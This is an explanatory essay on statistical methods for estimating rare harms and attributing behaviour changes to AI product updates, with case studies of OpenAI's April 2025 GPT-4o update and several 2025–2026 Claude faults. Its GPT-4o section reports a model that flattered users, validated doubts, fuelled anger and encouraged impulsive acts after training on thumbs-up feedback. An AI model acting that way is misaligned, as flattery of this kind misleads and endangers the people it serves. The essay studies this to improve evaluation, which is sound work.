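Ordinary sampling needs many samples to measure rare behaviour, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if a behaviour occurs much less than once in n attempts, a test of n attempts will almost always find nothing, so it cannot reliably distinguish a rare behaviour from a vastly rarer one.

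*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. Researchers draw replies from a "proposal" model that gives harmful replies more readily, then correct for its bias by giving each reply a weight:

weight = probability under the real model / probability under the proposal model

Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies from the proposal model are harmful, and each is 10,000 times less likely under the real model. The estimated rate for the real model is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 replies to find one that is harmful.

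These estimates are difficult to check when the behaviour is very rare. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compared several methods on prompts intended to bypass a model's safeguards, using 1,024 samples for each method and 10,000 ordinary samples as the reference. A reference of that size would probably contain no examples of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 replies.

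Importance sampling of this kind also gives the risk for a particular question, but an operator needs the risk across everything its users ask. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each question in a small test is to produce a harmful reply, then uses the highest values to forecast the risk among up to 1,000 times as many questions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al.) takes anonymised conversations from an earlier OpenAI model and has a new model write the next reply, so the questions are at least real.

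OpenAI also tried to predict rates of bad behaviour in its products from WildChat, a public collection of older conversations. Of these predictions, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but far too imprecise to confirm that a rate has doubled. Running the old and new models on the same conversations should cancel some of the error, since both would be tested on the same unrepresentative questions.

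### One update gives one comparison

A single update provides only one before-and-after comparison, so confounding remains a problem even if behaviour is measured perfectly. Grading more replies makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the effect of a news event on the day of the update.

If the same update reached 25 regions in different weeks, unrelated local events would raise the rate in some regions and lower it in others, so their typical effect on the average would be one fifth as large as in a single region. Averaging across 25 different model updates would also cancel some coincidences, but it would estimate the average effect of those updates, which would do little to help a company learn whether Friday's update was harmful.

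*Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) reports that the operator of a design platform replaced several older models with one newer model during an experiment. Server errors in the experiment's control group fell from 1.3% to 0.33%, and the share of tasks that finished within a minute rose from 47% to 53%. The paper does not attribute these improvements to the new model, because traffic and season changed over the same period.

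Earlier updates also distort the pre-period. Suppose the appliance maker's harmful share was 0.8% until an update on 1 June lowered it to 0.4%, and another update on 1 July raised it to 0.6%. The July update increased the harmful share by half, but an analyst who uses May and June as the pre-period gets an average of 0.6% and concludes that it had no effect. Using only June gives the right answer but discards half the pre-period data. A similar choice arises in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which studies opinions of chatbots on Reddit and bases the length of its comparison periods on the usual gaps between a company's releases. An analyst can instead keep the longer period and model the June update as a separate jump, but must then estimate another quantity.

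That is possible only if the analyst knows about the earlier update. The largest shift in the interview agent's scores came around 1 June, seven weeks after the last recorded update to the live product. Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether the cause was an unrecorded change, a change by the model's supplier, a delayed effect of the April update or a different mix of candidates. This problem especially affects companies that build on someone else's model. *Silent Updates* (2026) investigates whether outsiders can tell from public documentation when a deployed model has changed.

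Outsiders can sometimes find the date of an update themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly requests a single token (a word or part of a word) from a model and tracks the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The test can detect one step of additional training and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. The appliance maker could use it to decide where its pre-period should begin, but not to determine whether the new version is more harmful than the old.

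### Placebo dates

An analyst with only one update can still repeat the analysis on placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened, and see where the real result ranks among the placebo results. In Zhang and Esposito's study, the agent's model supplier publicly launched new versions on three dates, but the agent kept using the old ones, so these dates should show no effect. Two of them were too close to a real update to be useful. Around the third, the agent's score changed by 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 around the real update 11 days earlier.

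The result is encouraging, but one placebo date is very little evidence. The p-value for such a comparison is

p = (placebo dates with an effect at least as large + 1) / (placebo dates + 1)

If the update had no effect and all the dates are comparable, its result is equally likely to have any rank. With one placebo date, it would rank first half the time by chance. With nine, it would rank first one time in ten, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. An analyst needs 19 placebo dates to reach 0.05. A larger jump doesn't change this limit, because the calculation uses only the ranks. A jump 100 times larger than any other would still be convincing, but that conclusion would depend on a judgement about how large ordinary jumps can be.

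Few AI products have enough history without important changes to provide 19 comparable dates. In the rare-harm example, each comparison uses 46 days of data, so nine separate comparisons would need 414 days without such a change, and 19 would need 874 days, or about two years and five months. A company that updates its model every two months can fit one such comparison between updates.

Each additional estimate from an overlapping period adds little information because it reuses much of the same data. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) calculated 66 placebo estimates from periods that shared most of their months. Neighbouring estimates were so similar that the study did not treat their spread as a standard error. It used their average to show that the apparent effects of ChatGPT's release matched trends that had begun earlier.

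Placebo dates are good at exposing such trends. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) tested for changes in scientific writing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and, for most of its collections of papers, after four earlier dates. For the use of em dashes in AI papers, the estimated effects at the earlier dates were 0.47, 0.81, 0.96 and 1.18, compared with 2.35 at the real one. The effect at the real date is much larger, but the estimates had been growing every year, so some of the 2.35 probably belongs to a trend that was already accelerating. With four placebo dates, the smallest possible p-value is 0.2. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) found significant changes in headlines even after the release of Gopher, a model that apparently never had a public website, so journalists are very unlikely to have used it to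 write them.

A company can also compare an update with its earlier ones to see whether it changed behaviour more than updates usually do. This may be more useful, since any new model will change the replies somewhat. But at six updates a year, collecting 19 earlier updates would take more than three years, and by then the product, its users and the judge would probably have changed too much for the oldest ones to be comparable.

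## When changes ship together or overlap

Even with a perfect measure of harm and years of stable history, a company could not use a time series to separate two changes that reached the same users at the same moment. Suppose the appliance maker had released the prompt edit and the manual-search tool together on Monday, to every customer, and the harmful share had jumped from 0.5% to 2.5%. A regression that estimates both effects would be

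yₜ = α + β₁D₁ₜ + β₂D₂ₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the harmful share on day t, α is the share before the changes and εₜ is noise. D₁ₜ is an indicator for the prompt edit, which equals 0 on days without the edit and 1 on days with it. D₂ₜ is the same for the tool. β₁ and β₂ are the two effects. Written as columns with one row per day, both indicators are 0 up to Sunday and 1 from Monday on. Because the columns are identical, the equation reduces to

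yₜ = α + (β₁ + β₂)Dₜ + εₜ

The data determine only the sum of the two effects, which is 2 points. They fit equally well whether the edit adds 2 points and the tool adds none, each adds 1, or the tool adds 5 and the edit removes 3. Waiting longer doesn't help, because each new day adds the same number to both columns. The columns would differ only if the tool had reached a different share of customers than the edit, or if the company had withdrawn one change before the other.

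Software may still print an answer. Many regression programs drop one of the two columns and attribute the whole effect to the other. A Bayesian program splits the effect according to the prior. With bell-curve priors centred on zero and plenty of data, each change gets a share proportional to its prior variance. If the analyst assumes that tools typically have twice the effect of prompt edits, the tool's prior variance is four times as large, so the program reports 1.6 points for the tool and 0.4 for the edit, a split that comes entirely from the analyst's assumption.

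### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released several changes to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, as one set of model weights, so nobody could undo them separately. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this update, which went out on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

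OpenAI normally tests training changes one at a time, then combines them into a single model and tests that. The changes in this update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was a new reward signal, a score that training is designed to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

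Attributing the harm to the release was fairly easy because users complained as soon as they had the new version. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the update while others kept the old model. This gave a good comparison between versions, but OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy to compare. The test measured whether people liked the replies, and they did. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back each day. The team that checks ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off.

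Attributing the harm to any one ingredient was much harder, because every reply from HH reflected all of them. OpenAI would have needed to compare HH with versions that each left one ingredient out. It may have had some, since engineers had made many candidates with slightly different recipes, but neither of its public accounts reports such a comparison.

The explanations vary. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account described a combination of changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined HH's ingredients found a single cause, too much weight on conversations that users had liked. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, also suspects the new reward signal, arguing that training with several rewards tends to raise whichever is easiest to raise.

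All of these accounts include user feedback, which could plausibly have caused the sycophancy because people often like agreeable replies. It is less clear that the other factors were necessary. The statement that the changes "looked beneficial individually" is weak evidence that the other factors were needed, because OpenAI's tests before launch did not track sycophancy. The feedback signal could have been harmful by itself without anyone noticing.

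### What the recovery could show

OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday night, which OpenAI says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that on Tuesday the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones. An analyst who compared Sunday with Wednesday would therefore measure the combined effect of the new prompt and the old model. To separate the two effects, the analyst could use only the hours between the two fixes and the short period when free and paying users had different models.

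The prompt edit also led people to the wrong cause. An OpenAI employee wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and had found an "antidote". Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the two prompts. The old one included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", which the new one replaced with an instruction to avoid flattery, and Willison at first described the old prompt as the cause. He later corrected this. OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase was not the cause, and other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. An instruction to avoid flattery can reduce flattery whatever its cause, so a remedy that works doesn't identify the cause.

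According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled back the April release, HH, to a March version called GG that was also too sycophantic. They report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Suppose 1% of replies were sycophantic before March, 2% under GG and 5% under HH. The rollback would remove the April release's entire effect of 3 percentage points, but users would still get sycophantic replies twice as often as before March.

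### When two effects do not add up

OpenAI's longer account describes a possible interaction, the part of a joint effect that is absent when each change is made alone. Suppose the appliance maker could measure the harmful share under every combination of its prompt edit and its tool:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Prompt asking for shorter replies | 1.5% | 8.5% |

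Each change alone adds 1 point of harm, but together they add 8, so

interaction = 8 − 1 − 1 = 6 points

This could happen if the tool supplies repair steps and safety warnings from technicians' manuals, and the new prompt makes the model cut the warnings to save space.

In this case, there is no single answer to which change caused the harm. Without the tool, the harmful share would have been 1.5% instead of 8.5%, so the tool's effect is 7 points. By the same reasoning, the prompt edit's effect is also 7 points. Both figures are correct, although they add up to 14 points and the two changes together raised the harmful share by only 8. Releasing the changes at different times doesn't give a single answer either, because even a perfect forecast would attribute 1 point to whichever change came first and 7 points to the second.

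The company can still decide what to do. Rolling back either change removes 7 of the 8 points, so it could start by rolling back the one it values less. It would go wrong only if it concluded that the change it kept was harmless.

The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or ratios. Each change alone triples the harmful share, from 0.5% to 1.5%. If effects multiplied, both together would produce nine times 0.5%, or 4.5%. The observed 8.5% is 4 points higher than that, compared with 6 points higher than expected if effects added. Two changes whose effects simply multiply would show an interaction in percentage points but not in ratios.

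If the company needs to divide the 8 points between the two changes, one convention is the Shapley split, which averages the harm each change adds over every order in which the changes could have shipped. The tool adds 1 point if it ships first and 7 if it ships second, so its share is (1 + 7)/2 = 4 points. The prompt edit's share is also 4 points.

The shares always add up to the total, and a change that makes no difference in any combination gets none of it. But a change that is harmless alone can still get a share. If the tool alone adds 3 points, the edit alone adds none and together they add 8, the tool gets (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5 points and the edit gets (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. Whether the edit should get those 2.5 points is a question of fairness, which the data can't settle. The shares also don't show how much a rollback would prevent. In the first example, each change has a share of 4 points,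 but removing either one would prevent 7.

The Shapley split also requires knowing the harm under every combination of changes. Three changes have eight combinations and ten have 1,024, most of which no customer will ever have used.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026 Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that overlapped only partly, which makes their effects easier to separate than if they had fully coincided. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic had found in tests that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users disagreed with this trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

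The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume, but the program cleared it again at every later turn and kept only the most recent block. Claude kept working with less and less of that record, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

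The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. This was also an interaction, but it helped those users. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

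On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, after broader tests showed a drop.

Anthropic fixed the problems faster than it explained them. In mid-April, it acknowledged only the effort setting to Axios, though it had already restored the higher default for many users and fixed the bug.

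### What the dates could separate

Counting the day of each release as "on" and the day of each reversal as "off", Anthropic's dates give this table:

| Dates in 2026 | Lower effort | Caching bug | Length limits | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | On | Off | Off | 22 |
| 26 March–6 April | On | On | Off | 12 |
| 7–9 April | Off | On | Off | 3 |
| 10–15 April | Off | Off | Off | 6 |
| 16–19 April | Off | Off | On | 4 |

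No two of the three columns are identical, so a regression can estimate an effect for each change. The first two changes also appear in all four possible combinations, which allows it to estimate their interaction:

yₜ = α + β₁D₁ₜ + β₂D₂ₜ + β₁₂D₁ₜD₂ₜ + β₃D₃ₜ + εₜ

The product D₁ₜD₂ₜ is 1 only on days with both the lower effort and the bug. Suppose the outcome series is complaints per 1,000 sessions. It averages 10 with none of the changes, 14 with lower effort alone, 16 with the bug alone, 26 with both, and 13 with the length limits alone. Then α is 10, β₁ is 4, β₂ is 6 and β₃ is 3. The interaction is 26 − 14 − 16 + 10 = 6.

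These estimates are uncertain because the bug was active alone on only three of the 47 days. If the daily figures vary independently with a standard deviation of 3, the 95% interval for the interaction runs from about 1 to 11, and those three days contribute more than half of the estimate's variance. Using complaints makes the estimates less reliable because people may report problems late. If they take three days, the complaints from 7 to 9 April are about the days when both changes were on.

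An analyst might leave out the interaction to get narrower intervals. With these figures, the regression would then estimate 6.0 extra complaints for lower effort, whose true effect alone is 4, and 10.8 for the bug, whose true effect alone is 6. The interval for the bug would be less than half as wide as before, but it would be centred on nearly twice the bug's true effect alone. Most of the information about the bug comes from comparing the 12 days when both changes were on with the 22 days of lower effort alone, so the estimate mostly reflects the bug's effect when effort is already lower.

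The Claude Code logs in the independent audit ended on 1 April, so they included no days with the bug alone. Any analysis of those logs can estimate only the sum of the bug's effect and its interaction with lower effort.

A second outcome series, the rate at which customers use up their allowances, could help separate the effects of lower effort from those of the bug. Lower effort slows usage because the model thinks less. The bug increased usage because the altered conversations no longer matched the copies that Anthropic's servers had stored to avoid reprocessing them. A rise in both complaints and usage from 26 March would therefore suggest that the bug was responsible. Anthropic believes the bug caused the separate reports of allowances running out early.

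### Changes missing from the table

The regression also assumes that nothing else affected quality. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists 30 versions of Claude Code between 13 March and 18 April, most with several changes. Few of these changes seem likely to have affected the quality of the model's work, but two coincide with the bug, which complicates the estimate.

On 26 March, the day the bug appeared, Anthropic added a message suggesting that users who returned after 75 minutes or more clear the conversation. Clearing a conversation, like the bug, leaves Claude without its earlier reasoning. The message reached nearly the same sessions as the bug, which also affected those idle for 60 to 75 minutes. On 10 April, one version fixed both the bug and a fault that could lose context when users resumed large sessions. If Claude became less forgetful that day, either fix could be responsible.

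The dates for lower effort also seem to depend on the customer's subscription. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* announces the original switch to lower effort for Max and Team subscribers on Opus 4.6. The notes for 7 April restore high effort for Team, Enterprise and several other groups, but do not mention the individual plans, Pro and Max. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) shows that Pro and Max customers using Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 moved from medium to high effort only in late April. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117* lists that change in the version after the one that ended the length limits.

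If these notes are right, a Max subscriber who stayed with Opus 4.6 and the default setting had lower effort for the whole period in the table. That subscriber therefore had no days with only the bug and no days without any of the three changes. A single regression for all customers, using the published dates, would wrongly count many of them as having high effort.

### Estimates that contain another change's effect

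When changes reach different customers on different dates, an analyst can also compare the groups of customers. The usual approach is a regression with an indicator for each change, each group and each day. Econometricians have shown that the estimated effects of the changes can still mix, even when the regression includes every change.

*Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2021) gives an example with two equally large schools that randomly assign pupils to a small class, a class with a teaching aide or an ordinary class. In the first school, 5% of pupils get a small class and 45% get an aide. In the second, 45% get each. Small classes have no effect on any pupil, while an aide raises scores by 1 in the second school and has no effect in the first. A regression with indicators for both treatments and for the school nevertheless estimates the effect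 of small classes as −0.47.

The error arises because the regression uses a single estimate of the effect of an aide for both schools. That estimate is too low for the second school, so the regression overestimates the school's baseline score to compensate. Pupils in small classes there then score below the estimated baseline, which makes small classes look harmful. The bias disappears if aides have the same effect in both schools, or if each school assigns the two treatments independently. An analyst can also avoid it by letting the effects differ between schools. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reanalysed a real trial of small classes and aides, they found very little bias, so the problem is not always serious.

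de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments*, prove a similar result for groups followed over time, where treatments can overlap as the Claude Code changes did. The estimate for one treatment is a weighted sum of its own effects in different groups and periods, plus a weighted sum of the other treatments' effects. The weights on the other treatments add up to zero, so their contribution cancels if their effects are the same everywhere, but not otherwise. Some weights on the treatment's own effects can be negative too, so a change that did harm in every group could appear beneficial. The result also assumes that no indicator duplicates the others, so it offers no help with changes that share a start time and exposure.

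Suppose Team customers got lower effort and the bug in the same week, while Max customers got only the bug. Complaints rise by 5 per 1,000 sessions for Team and by 2 for Max. The difference of 3 measures the effect of lower effort only if the bug adds as many complaints for Team as for Max. If Team customers leave sessions idle more often, the bug alone might add 5 complaints per 1,000 sessions for Team and 2 for Max, and lower effort would have had no effect.

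To avoid this, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille use only comparisons between a group for which one treatment changes and a group that starts with the same treatments and keeps them. If the release notes are right, Claude Code provided such a comparison on 7 April. Until then, Team and Max customers on Opus 4.6 had both lower effort and the bug. Team customers then returned to high effort, and Max customers did not. The bug continued to affect both groups for three days, until the fix on 10 April. An analyst could apply difference-in-differences to the two groups' complaints.

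The result would be the effect of lower effort with the bug present, estimated from three days of data. The stricter method often leaves little data to work with. In de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's application, a study of daycare regulations, only a few of the groups whose rules changed had a valid match. But adding treatments to the ordinary regression can be worse than leaving them out. In the same study, the largest possible bias was almost five times greater with both regulations in the regression than with one.

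### The length limits and the new model

Anthropic introduced the length limits on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. It was also the default model for Max and Team Premium customers (Anthropic, 2026). Its default effort was "xhigh", a new level above high, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. From 16 to 19 April, an indicator for the release of Opus 4.7 would be identical to the indicator for the length limits. The 3 extra complaints in the invented example could come from the limits, the model, the new effort level or people's reactions to unfamiliar behaviour.

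Separating the data by model helps because the instruction also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, whose weights did not change that day. If their replies became worse on 16 April, Opus 4.7 could not be the direct cause. The mix of users could still change, since people who moved to Opus 4.7 at once may have had harder tasks than those who stayed. Sonnet 4.6 might give a cleaner comparison than Opus 4.6 because fewer of its users would have had a reason to switch to a new Opus model.

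Opus 4.7 has no pre-period, so an analyst would have to compare its replies before and after Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Even that date may be uncertain, because InfoQ reports that a user still found the instruction in the system prompt after its announced removal. The user wrote a script to counter five kinds of failure and found that the results improved, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script countered all five at once, and, as with OpenAI's prompt edit, a remedy can work without reversing the cause.

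Anthropic could establish what the instruction did without relying on complaints, by running an ablation. Its engineers removed individual lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each on a broader set of tests than they had used before release. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The model and the tasks stayed the same within each comparison, so neither the launch of Opus 4.7 nor a change in its users could explain the result. Removing a line from a prompt takes seconds, but separating the ingredients of GPT-4o's update by ablation would have required retraining the model each time an ingredient was removed.

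A 3% drop is also small enough that chance could explain it. If a model normally completes 80% of tasks and the drop is 3 percentage points, a company would need about 2,800 runs with each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Using the same tasks for both versions would reduce that number. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs or say how many tests showed no drop. Chance is a less likely explanation because two models showed the same result, but we can't tell how much less likely.

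An ablation also measures a line's effect only alongside the rest of the prompt. Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". If the instruction interacted with those changes, removing one of them might also have restored some of the lost quality.

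## When a change reaches only part of the traffic

Each of the three Claude Code changes reached a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, as InfoQ notes. A slice is a part of the traffic with some feature in common, such as the model, the app version or the type of chip that produced the reply. When a fault affects only one slice, a measurement across all traffic mixes a few damaged replies with many sound ones, which dilutes the effect:

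effect on the total = exposure × effect within the exposed slice

Suppose a model completes 80% of its tasks, and a fault lowers this to 60% for the requests it reaches. If it reaches 0.8% of requests, the overall completion rate falls by 0.008 × 20, or 0.16 percentage points. If it reaches 16%, the rate falls by 3.2 points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.16 points, a company that grades random replies would need about 980,000 from before the fault and as many from after it. If the fault reached 16% of requests, the company would need about 2,600 on each side. If it knew which requests the fault had reached, it could compare about 80 of them with 80 others. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar rule of thumb for online experiments. When a feature reaches 5% of users, estimating its effect among those users and multiplying by 5% reduces the variance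 of the overall estimate about 20-fold.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

The 20-point loss is invented, but the two exposures come from a real incident. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces a decline in the quality of Claude's replies in August and early September 2025 to three faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

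| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September | All three, at very different rates |
| Output contained stray characters or broken code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August–2 September | Anthropic's own, on TPUs |
| Software chose the wrong next token | Haiku 3.5; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August; rollbacks from 4 September | Anthropic's own, on TPUs |

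The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens, the most text it could take in at once. The postmortem doesn't explain why these servers gave worse replies to ordinary, shorter requests. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

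Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same exchange were likely to go there too. Suppose someone sends 100 messages in five conversations of 20. If each message had a separate 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, this person would have a 55% chance of having at least one message misrouted, and usually only one or two would be. If the first message in each conversation fixed the server for the rest, the chance would be only 4%, but anyone affected would have all 20 messages in a conversation misrouted. Some people would then see a dramatic decline while most saw none.

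Clustering weakens the evidence here too: eighty misrouted replies from four conversations are closer to four observations than to eighty.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the incident had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share of requests misrouted was far lower, even in the worst hour, so a change can affect very different shares of users and requests.

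### The change that enlarged an older fault

Load balancing spreads requests across servers so that none is overloaded. According to the postmortem, a routine load-balancing change on 29 August accidentally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident record, supports the timing. Its 9 September entry, eight days before the postmortem, describes a Sonnet 4 fault that began on 5 August and grew from 29 August. The entry doesn't mention load balancing, and outsiders don't have the routing data to confirm the cause.

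To apply a date-based method to this case, suppose again that misrouted requests lose 20 points. Exposure is 0.8% until 28 August and, for simplicity, 10% every day from 29 August to 4 September. The overall loss is therefore 0.16 points for 24 days and 2 points for 7 days. For each candidate, the forecast continues the last value before the candidate's date, and the estimate is the average loss from that date until 4 September. The table leaves out any harm from the other two faults.

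| Date | Candidate change | Estimated loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Routing fault | 0.58 |
| 25 August | TPU misconfiguration | 1.17 |
| 26 August | New token-selection code | 1.29 |
| 29 August | Load balancing | 1.84 |

A rule like Praxium's, which picks the largest average effect, would select the load-balancing change. Even the 0.58 points for the routing fault come mostly from the last week. An analyst who looked only at the first 24 days would have to detect a loss of 0.16 points, but with 2,000 graded replies a day, chance alone typically moves a 24-day average by about 0.18 points.

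The load-balancing change caused most of the harm in this example. Reversing it would have cut the loss from 2 points to 0.16, but the routing fault would have remained, and another shift in traffic could have increased the loss again. With a correct router, the load-balancing change would presumably have done no damage, so the harm came from an interaction between the change and the fault. Engineers who searched the load-balancing code for the defect would not have found it there.

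Measuring the misrouted requests separately would have shown that their quality loss stayed at 20 points after 29 August, while their share of traffic jumped from 0.8% to 10%. If the load-balancing change had itself damaged the replies, quality would have changed among the misrouted requests or the correctly routed ones.

The token-selection fault was also older than the change that exposed it. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable next token, because steps in the calculation that used different numerical precision ranked different tokens as most probable. They added a workaround. On 26 August 2025, new code fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which the engineers thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also hidden a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For some batch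 sizes and model configurations, this shortcut returned completely wrong results.

A date-based method could have identified a useful rollback here, because the old code still contained the workaround. But it would not have found the underlying fault, which Anthropic and the team that maintains Google's compiler then had to repair. Anthropic also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

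### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Anthropic's first public explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted on 30 August in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, covered only part of the problem. Anthropic said that an update to the software that runs the models had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, and that it had rolled the update back. Sonnet 4's routing fault was near its worst at the time, but it did not become public until 9 September, five weeks after it began. On 12 September, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models.

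Users had only dates as evidence. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), written by a customer, gives new usage limits as a suspected cause because they arrived on 28 August. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The customer's piece also asks for exact rollout times and routing percentages, which would have been much better evidence than matching dates.

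Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic says it first tries changes on small "canary" groups, but a fault like the misrouting is hard to detect there because it affects so few requests. A canary group of 1,000 requests would contain about eight misrouted ones. If misrouting lowered the success rate of those eight by 20 percentage points, it would add fewer than two failures to the usual 200.

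The three faults also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not appear to share a cause. The token-selection fault was especially hard to trace because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it or whether a debugging tool was on. Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately link them to that day's load-balancing change.

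Stray characters were a more helpful symptom. A few English-speaking users received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply. This almost never happens when the software works, so an increase is noticeable even when the fault affects only a small share of traffic. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

### When one request affects another

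The dilution formula assumes that a change has no effect on the requests it does not reach. Without that assumption, if e is the exposure, the formula becomes

effect on the total = e × effect on exposed requests + (1 − e) × effect on other requests

Statisticians call the assumption "no interference". If zᵢ is the version that handles request i, and Yᵢ is the outcome of that request, then

Yᵢ(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = Yᵢ(zᵢ)

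A comparison of traffic with and without the change assumes that each request's outcome depends on the version it received and not on the versions other requests received. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), which compares two prompt formats, considers this assumption credible for its 320 requests because they were independent and shared no conversation or memory. Requests to an AI product with millions of users share much more, so the assumption is less credible there.

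Server load is the simplest example. Suppose replies take 10 seconds, and a company applies a setting that adds 4 seconds of reasoning to half of its requests. The extra work also lengthens the queue, which adds 3 seconds to every request. Replies now take 17 seconds with the new setting and 13 without it. The two groups differ by 4 seconds, so the simple dilution formula gives an average delay of 2 seconds, but the true average delay is 5 seconds.

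Engineers have made this mistake with internet traffic. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) describes a limit on data rates that reduced congestion when applied widely. An A/B test didn't show the reduction because the limited and unlimited traffic shared the same links and queues. Sharing can even reverse a comparison. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model with a 240-second deadline did slightly better with reasoning than without it when requests ran one at a time, but did better without reasoning when requests shared a graphics processor. The test covered only 18 decisions in each condition, so the reversal could be chance.

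Load can change the content of a reply as well as its speed. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a different result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies varying batch sizes as the main reason that a model can answer the same question differently even when it always picks the most probable token. These differences may be harmless on average, but the token-selection fault in Claude appeared only at certain batch sizes, so other people's requests could help determine whether someone got a faulty reply.

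Routing can move harm from one group of requests to another. In January 2026, mismatched server configurations caused the load balancer to distribute traffic unevenly and overload some servers, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). An analyst who used the overloaded servers as a control for the others would have understated the damage or even found an improvement.

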